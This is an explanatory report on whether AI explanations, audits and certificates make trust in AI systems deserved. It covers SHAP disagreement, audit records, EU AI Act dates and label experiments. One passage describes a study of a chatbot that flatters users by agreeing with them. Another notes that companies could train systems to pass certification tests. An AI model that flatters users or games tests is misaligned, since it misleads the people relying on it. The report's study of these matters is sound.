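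*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods calculate different things and "it would be strange if they agreed". In the invented example, the first column shows why the applicant is riskier than average, and the second shows which features the risk is most sensitive to. Before concluding that two methods really disagree, a researcher should check that they explain the same output, use the same baseline and are precise enough.

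This defence of the methods is fair, but an applicant who reads that the loan's length was "the main factor" doesn't know what the lender measured or which comparison group it used. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this defence and reply that the differences between methods are their point, because the operator chooses which one to use. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* proposes that developers of explanation methods specify when people can and can't trust the results. This would help an auditor spot a badly chosen method, but the operator could still choose among the suitable ones.

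### The operator's interest in the choice

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. A company that builds a skin-cancer detector and the doctors who use it both want it to work, so they can learn from several different explanations. A bank and an applicant who wants to contest a refusal have opposing interests, and the bank knows the applicant may use the explanation against it.

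An applicant needs a true explanation to contest a decision or do better next time. But Bordt and colleagues argue that there is generally no single true reason for a complicated model's decision. They compare the problem to clustering, in which software sorts data into groups. Some groupings are plainly bad, but there may be no fact about which of two sensible ones is correct. Similarly, researchers can reject a method whose explanations don't depend on the model, but they can't show that SHAP is more correct than LIME. The operator can therefore choose the method, its settings, the comparison group and even the model, and has a reason to prefer whatever makes the decision hardest to contest.

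In one demonstration, researchers trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. An auditor who saw only the explanations might not have known whether the system had learned anything.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that tells a woman she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. The lender deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have been approved if she were a man. Researchers have also shown that operators can manipulate explanations to mislead people. Explanations can also vary without any bad intent. Martens and colleagues note that an approximate version of SHAP, run twice on the same case with different random numbers, may produce two different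 lists of important features.

The explanation also depends on the choice of model. Thackshanaramana made 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between models that gave the same prediction. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, often didn't. In one illustration, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

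Both explanations may still be faithful, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the data used for comparison. If two models have different SHAP values with the same comparison data, they must give different outputs for some other people, and an auditor who can run new cases may be able to find out who those people are.

The adversarial argument has limits. A lender loses business when it refuses good borrowers, so its interests partly align with theirs. Bordt and colleagues also accept that a party who expects repeated questioning has a reason to give correct explanations, provided that someone can test them. Auditors can test some explanations quite easily. If a lender claims it would have approved an 11-month loan, an auditor can enter that loan term and check the result. But an auditor with this access can test the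 decisions directly, which leads Bordt and colleagues to conclude that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless".

### Data scientists and their tools

An explanation that misleads a loan applicant might not mislead an auditor, who is usually an expert, but an early study of professionals was not encouraging. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues gave 11 AI professionals at Microsoft a model trained on income data from the 1994 US census, along with two popular interpretability tools. The tools used charts to show which features the model had relied on most.

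MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) reports that explanation tools sometimes helped study participants notice missing values in the data. But participants often misread the tools' charts and trusted them too much, and some couldn't describe what a chart showed. The tools made participants more willing to deploy the model even when they felt something wasn't quite right, and even when the researchers had altered the output so that the explanations made no sense.

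A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion. Many were happy to use the charts to decide whether to deploy a model, although they admitted they didn't understand the mathematics. Kaur was surprised to see people "justify oddities in the data by creating narratives that explained them". Participants in the random emotion meter experiment had excused strange readings in much the same way, but the professionals' job was to find such problems.

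Eleven people are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and the account doesn't describe a comparison group without the tools. But the study shows that professional experience alone doesn't keep people from being misled by a meaningless explanation.

### Looking for a hidden flaw

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether ordinary people would notice severe discrimination. They built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass, ignoring grades, test scores and everything else in the candidates' records.

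The 83 participants each looked at eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and basic information about who had made the model. One group saw only this, a second also saw statistics on the model's accuracy, and a third saw those statistics and further details about the candidates. All the extra information was correct, but none of it helped people judge whether the model was fair.

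People who saw the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the other two groups. They also followed 89% of its wrong predictions, compared with 75%. Their trust scores averaged 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people who saw the least information. Of the 28 people in that least-informed group, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody completely worked out the model's rule.

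The results for perceived fairness were less clear. Both groups with extra information rated the model as fairer towards different races (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.9), but the groups' ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the feature weights, which would have pointed to race and gender, so the experiment doesn't show that a good explanation would have failed. But an operator with something to hide could leave out the same information, and people who saw more information seemed less aware that anything was missing.

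The model was 93.7% accurate overall, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. The difference is small because few of the candidates were Black men. A table of results by group would have shown the problem immediately, since the predicted pass rate was 0% for Black men and 100% for everyone else.

Other experiments have had better results. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a test with a biased image classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves. Significantly fewer people trusted it after they saw an explanation that highlighted the bias. In *NoMatterXAI* (2024), explanations helped participants rank three text classifiers with measured bias levels of 17.1%, 5.5% and 0.7%. The researchers had given them a definition of bias and told them what to compare. The researchers also warn that nobody can measure a model's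 bias from individual predictions.

In these successful tests, the researchers already knew that a flaw existed and used explanations that could reveal it. An auditor of a real system has neither advantage. A bad explanation can also be worse than none. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), uninformative explanations made people less able to predict a classifier's decisions.

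### The records and access an audit needs

An auditor can look for errors without relying on the operator's explanations, but needs access to the system and several kinds of records. Most of the examples below are invented, but the bar exam model is real.

| What the auditor needs | An error it could reveal | What an explanation might show |
|---|---|---|
| Logged inputs and outputs | The lender's software recorded an income of $52,000 as $5,200. | Low income, which is faithful to the wrong input |
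| Outcomes | People with a predicted risk of 40% default only 20% of the time. | Weights that add up to the wrong prediction |
| Random samples that include unremarkable decisions | The lender approved someone who clearly couldn't afford the loan. | Nothing, if nobody asks why the loan was approved |
| Results by group | A model predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam. | Ordinary-looking details about each candidate |
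| The ability to run new cases | A refusal becomes an approval when only the applicant's sex changes. | Other changes that would also have led to approval |

The logs need to record which version of the system made each decision. The auditor can then rerun old inputs and check that the outputs match. Without this check, the operator could give the auditor access to a different system from the one it used. The logs also need to cover all decisions, so that the auditor can draw a random sample instead of accepting the operator's selection. The auditor can then find errors that nobody questioned because the decisions were expected.

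Outcomes are harder to get for people the lender refused. The lender could approve a few of them at random to see whether they repay. Suppose it approves 50 with an average predicted risk of 40%, and 10 default. The observed default rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. Even this small sample would show that the system had overestimated their risk. SHAP values can't show this because they only explain how the system arrived at its predictions.

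Approving these loans costs money, and in medicine or criminal justice a similar experiment could be dangerous. An auditor may then have to use other evidence, such as a second test, or loans that other lenders made to the same people. That evidence can be biased as well, since applicants who found another lender may be safer than those who didn't.

Results by group depend on which standard the auditor applies. Bordt and colleagues mention two common ones. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group, while equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among people who would repay. In another invented example, a lender receives 500 applications from each of two groups:

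| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 | 300 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 360 (90%) | 270 (90%) |
| Approved in total | 400 (80%) | 300 (60%) |

The system meets the standard of equal opportunity but not demographic parity. Auditors therefore need to state their standard before they see the figures, or they may be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer they want. If they let the lender choose the standard, the lender has the same freedom it has with explanations.

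Running new cases can quickly reveal a rule that uses race or sex directly. With the bar exam model, an auditor could enter a Black man's profile, change only the sex, and see the prediction go from fail to pass. This won't work for a system that doesn't receive race or sex but uses information related to them. An auditor can test such a system by comparing groups, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health-risk score.

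In what Bordt and colleagues call the minimalist scenario, an auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs. An auditor who also had the source code and training data could retrain the system with different settings and examine the data for errors. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that few auditors may have the resources for this. They also say researchers still need to work out which legal requirements an auditor can check with each kind of access.

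### What explanations still contribute

Once an auditor can query the system, only the operator's explanations can be called useless. Bordt and colleagues accept that an auditor's tests may resemble explanation methods, but they consider it important that the auditor designs and runs them.

An auditor can use explanations to form hypotheses and then test them on new cases. The German Credit dataset has 20 features, which make 190 possible pairs, so looking for a harmful combination by changing two features at a time could take a long time. If SHAP gives unusually large weights to the same two features in many refusals, the auditor can start with that pair. The explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one, because the auditor draws the conclusion from the test.

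According to Martens and colleagues, the main purposes of explanations include revealing faulty reasoning and improving models. Developers want to find faults before release, so they have less reason to choose flattering explanations for their own use. The professionals in Kaur's study may still have been too trusting, but they could have investigated each oddity in a chart.

Explanations can also help individuals. An audit can show that a lender wrongly refuses 5% of applicants without identifying most of them. An applicant who reads that the lender refused them because of an income of $5,200 can, if that figure is wrong, send in a payslip and get the decision changed. This works best for factual mistakes. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and an answer to the first question may give the applicant little to dispute about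 the second.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people need explanations to recognise and complain about violations of their rights. BEUC wants companies to provide explanations without being asked, which would help people who don't suspect anything is wrong. It also hopes explanations could reveal biased data or inadequate testing. An explanation of one refusal will rarely show this, so a complaint would often have to lead to an examination of the company's records.

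### EU law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for records and explanations. The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the fuller text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't specifically require lenders that use credit-scoring systems to record outcomes or link them to earlier decisions.

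The logging duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. These are the dates that matter here:

| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Logging for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
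| Logging for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market before the high-risk rules apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system without coming under the logging duty.

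The Omnibus also makes it easier to check results by group, which often requires sensitive data such as a person's ethnicity. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a new Article 4a lets developers and users of any AI system process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For systems that are not high-risk, the article expressly creates no duty to look for bias. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation they need for their work through the market regulator, which can request it from the company.

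Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't give people access to the system's logs or require the company to show that its decision was correct.

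It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions to the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A company could argue that the right covers nothing before then.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a firmer basis for demanding explanations of automated decisions. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues wrote that it contained no general right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice has since recognised such a right for automated decisions in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to BEUC, an algorithm had rated a woman as too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company withheld the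 reasons, partly by claiming that they were trade secrets. The court required the company to explain the procedure and principles behind her result in an intelligible form.

BEUC reads Article 86 as applying only where the GDPR doesn't already provide an explanation. This could matter when a loan officer makes the final decision, because the GDPR's special rules concern solely automated decisions. Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes based on a high-risk system's output.

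## Do audits and certificates bring trust into line?

Telling people the results of a check on an AI system has only partly corrected their trust in it. Certificates sometimes raise trust whether or not the system works well, and sometimes have no detectable effect. Labels that state a system's accuracy have helped people avoid bad systems, but people often didn't use the good system even when they could tell which one it was.

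An audit can lead to deserved trust in two ways. The auditor can inform users, so that they trust good systems more and bad ones less. Or someone can repair or withdraw a bad system, whatever its users think of it. Suppose an auditor finds that a lender's system wrongly refuses many applicants who want 48-month loans. If the lender only tells its loan officers, they have to believe the finding, remember it and work out which refusals to overturn. An officer who has always been wary of long loans may not believe it. If the lender repairs the system, the officer can trust it as much as before and will be wrong less often.

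Almost all the experiments are about informing users.

### Seals on online shops

In the early days of internet shopping, customers couldn't inspect a shop's security, so some shops displayed seals from organisations that had checked the shops. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) review the research on these seals in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*. The WebTrust seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but Houston and Taylor found in 1999 that customers who saw it expected better products. They called this an expectation gap. Later researchers found that people commonly misread such seals and relied on them too much.

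A certificate for the health-risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could truthfully have stated that the score predicted costs accurately, and a doctor might have taken this to mean that it measured illness accurately. An explanation can mislead in the same way when an applicant takes a true statement about one calculation as the reason for a refusal.

People can also rely on a certificate's presence and ignore its content, much as they accepted placebo explanations. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) tested seals for AI systems and found that the seals generally didn't affect trust, but people trusted the system more if they trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property, even though they understood these seals the least.

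Relying on a certificate's issuer can be sensible, because a patient can't evaluate a testing procedure but may know that an inspection agency has a good record. The patient's trust is warranted only to the extent that the agency tests the right things. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that dishonest developers can exploit gaps in technical verification, which leads people to misplace their trust in the verification itself.

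A more precise label might prevent misreadings, but people may not read it. Some people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) worried that the technical measures on an AI label would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. Another doubted whether anyone could rely on such a label "because that is such a specific thing".

### Certified systems that performed badly

In *Certified But Imperfect*, Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues examined what happens when people use a certified system and see how well it works. Their main conclusion, according to RC Trust (2026), the research centre where Wischnewski works, is that certificates raise expectations beyond what they can guarantee. The figures below come from a summary of the paper written by OwnYourAI, an AI consultancy.

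In the online experiment, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The system was certified for some participants and uncertified for others, and either version could be reliable or unreliable. Before using it, people trusted the certified system more (3.53 versus 3.19 on average) and were less vigilant (3.67 versus 3.87). Since a certified system could be unreliable, the certificate falsely reassured some of these people.

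After people had used the system, its reliability had the strongest influence on their trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer affected either directly. The certificate still lowered trust indirectly when the system performed badly, because a certified system fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did.

That loss of trust isn't necessarily a problem, because people should trust an unreliable system less. A certificate could help them notice faults by making bad performance more surprising, but only if they can see the errors. Doctors couldn't see the bias in the health-risk score by looking at individual patients, so a certificate would have made them less vigilant without helping them notice it.

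When the system was unreliable, people who saw a certificate were also more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the system's correct advice. OwnYourAI describes this as more appropriate reliance, but it is only one of Schemmer and colleagues' two measures of it. If the certificate also made people more likely to follow wrong advice, it made them more compliant without making them better at judging the advice.

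### A financial adviser with a mathematical proof

Formal verification should be the most informative kind of certificate. Testers try a system on a limited number of cases, whereas a proof covers every possible input. For a robo-advisor, software that invests people's money, Tausch and colleagues give this example of a property to prove:

for every customer x: if x avoids risk, the portfolio f(x) is low-risk

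(The full version adds that customers who seek risk may get riskier portfolios.) A program called a solver either proves the statement or finds a customer for whom it is false. A proof doesn't show that the investments will make money.

Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much to invest through an adviser at an online bank. One group got a robo-advisor with no information about its quality. A second group's robo-advisor had a certificate from TÜV, an inspection organisation best known for checking cars. A third group read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that theirs worked correctly. The last group had a certified human adviser.

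| | No quality information | Certified | Formally verified | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three robo-advisors. Tausch and colleagues ask in their title whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", and they point to the €15,000 difference in medians. But many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices could have changed the median a lot. The difference in means between the verified and unlabelled robo-advisors is €4,346, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −€3,200 to €11,900. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that verification led people to invest more without reporting more trust.

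The proof did make people feel they understood the robo-advisor better (3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 without any quality information). This is odd, because they couldn't read the proof and so could learn little from it about how the advisor worked.

It isn't clear why certification raised trust in the bacteria experiment but not in the robo-advisor experiment. If both used the same five-point scale, the robo-advisor groups were large enough to rule out a rise as large as the 0.34 points in the bacteria experiment. Participants may have believed the warning, in the text about the TÜV certificate, that it did not ensure that the robo-advisor functioned correctly. If so, stating a certificate's limits keeps people from reading too much into it but also removes most of its effect. The money was also imaginary, so participants had little reason to study the certificate or the proof.

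Participants then learned that, over five years, the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, a far larger difference than any between the robo-advisors. They were told that the result was due partly to the market and partly to the investment strategy, so some change in trust was reasonable. But a single result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, and people gave it much more weight than a certificate or proof.

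Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people for *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* and found that labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. *Beyond Black Boxes* likewise concludes that certification labels increase adoption by raising trust. These results matter to a company that wants customers, but they don't show whether the labels helped people distinguish good systems from bad ones.

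### Choosing among systems of hidden quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Life Gives You AI*. They recruited 330 people to make 30 decisions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, people could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Every correct answer earned money.

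Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. These bad systems did well on tests, but their poor training data made them fail in use. A group of 30 people, who had nine bad systems to avoid, saw each system's accuracy and the quality of its training data, so they could identify the good system with certainty.

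Erlei and colleagues compared people's choices with those of an ideal chooser who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and tries to earn as much as possible. With labels, the chance that a system is good is

good systems ÷ all systems with a high-accuracy label

If six of the ten systems are bad, four good systems and two bad ones have the label, so the chance that a labelled system is good is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. A person who picks a labelled system will be right 65% of the time on average (0.67 × 90% + 0.33 × 15%). Erlei and colleagues assumed that people deciding alone would be right about 55% of the time, so the ideal chooser hands the decision to the AI whenever it is likely to do better than that.

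| Bad systems | Expected accuracy without labels | Expected accuracy with labels | Decisions people handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 of 10 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 33% |

The last column combines people with and without labels, because labels made no significant difference to how often people used the AI. The paper's table of expected earnings differs slightly from these calculations but leads to the same choices. An ideal chooser would have handed every decision to the AI when three systems were bad and none when nine were. People did use the AI less when more systems were bad, but they adjusted far too little, even though they learned after every decision whether the answer was right.

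Labels helped people choose better systems. They reduced the odds of picking a bad one by about 91% when three systems were bad, 60% when six were and 55% when nine were. People with labels also got more answers right, by about 1.2 in every ten when three systems were bad and 0.8 when six were. When nine were bad, the gain in correct answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

The accuracy labels show that a true certificate can mislead. When nine of the systems are bad, three of the four with a high-accuracy label are bad, even though every label is correct. How much users should trust a certificate depends on how many bad systems can pass the test, and users usually don't know that number.

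Even the people who could identify the good system handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, and they earned 147 coins less on average than if they had handed over all of them. At 30 coins per correct answer, this is about five answers out of 30, which implies they got only about half of their own decisions right. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or remaining distrust might explain why people kept so many decisions, but they didn't test these explanations.

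The bad systems were also unrealistically bad, since a coin toss would be right half the time on these yes-or-no questions. Labels would probably help less if the difference in quality were smaller.

### Warnings and missing labels

A company may also publish an unfavourable result and keep the system as it is. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Explicit warnings about this tendency or its effects lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. But people felt just as understood, and the warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced them, so a researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that the warnings worked at least slightly.

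Companies usually have no reason to publish bad results voluntarily, but economists have argued that they might if buyers are suspicious enough. The best company publishes its results, buyers then think less of those that stay silent, and the next best company publishes too, until only the worst stays silent. This fails if buyers assume that a system without a label is about average, because a company with a poor result then does better to show no label.

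### Repairing or withdrawing the system

None of these experiments tests whether audits lead to better systems. Erlei and colleagues kept the mix of good and bad systems fixed, and in the other experiments the researchers chose which systems or labels people saw. Companies therefore had no chance to improve their products or lose their customers.

Research in other fields suggests that publishing results can change what companies offer. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to those with better grades. Public report cards also changed healthcare providers' behaviour, but gave them a reason to select patients by risk, since a hospital can improve its score by avoiding very sick people. An AI company could similarly train a system to do well on the certification test.

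The clearest example with AI systems is the health-risk score, where a trial version removed most of the bias. Doctors could have benefited from this correction without noticing the bias or changing their level of trust. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't measure doctors' trust, so the study shows that an audit can lead to a system that better deserves trust, but it doesn't show that doctors' trust changes as a result.

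In the setup of Erlei and colleagues' experiment, suppose six of the ten systems are bad and a regulator removes the four with low accuracy. Someone who picks at random from the rest will be right 65% of the time, as often as someone who reads every label correctly, so withdrawal also protects people who don't read the labels. But if nine systems are bad, the regulator removes six, and three of the remaining four are still bad. People who assume that every system on the market is good would then trust the wrong system most of the time.

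The regulator would also need to test how people use a system. According to OwnYourAI, experts interviewed for *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* (2026) wanted certification in medicine to assess the doctor and the AI together. A system that passes a test on its own could still do harm if doctors accept its few mistakes and reject its good advice.

Withdrawing faulty systems also makes trust depend on inspection. Warranted trust falls when a system gets worse, but shoppers wouldn't notice if a shop's scales became slightly inaccurate, so their trust wouldn't fall. It matches the quality of the scales only because an inspector removes bad ones. If the inspections stopped, shoppers would probably go on trusting the scales for some time without good reason.
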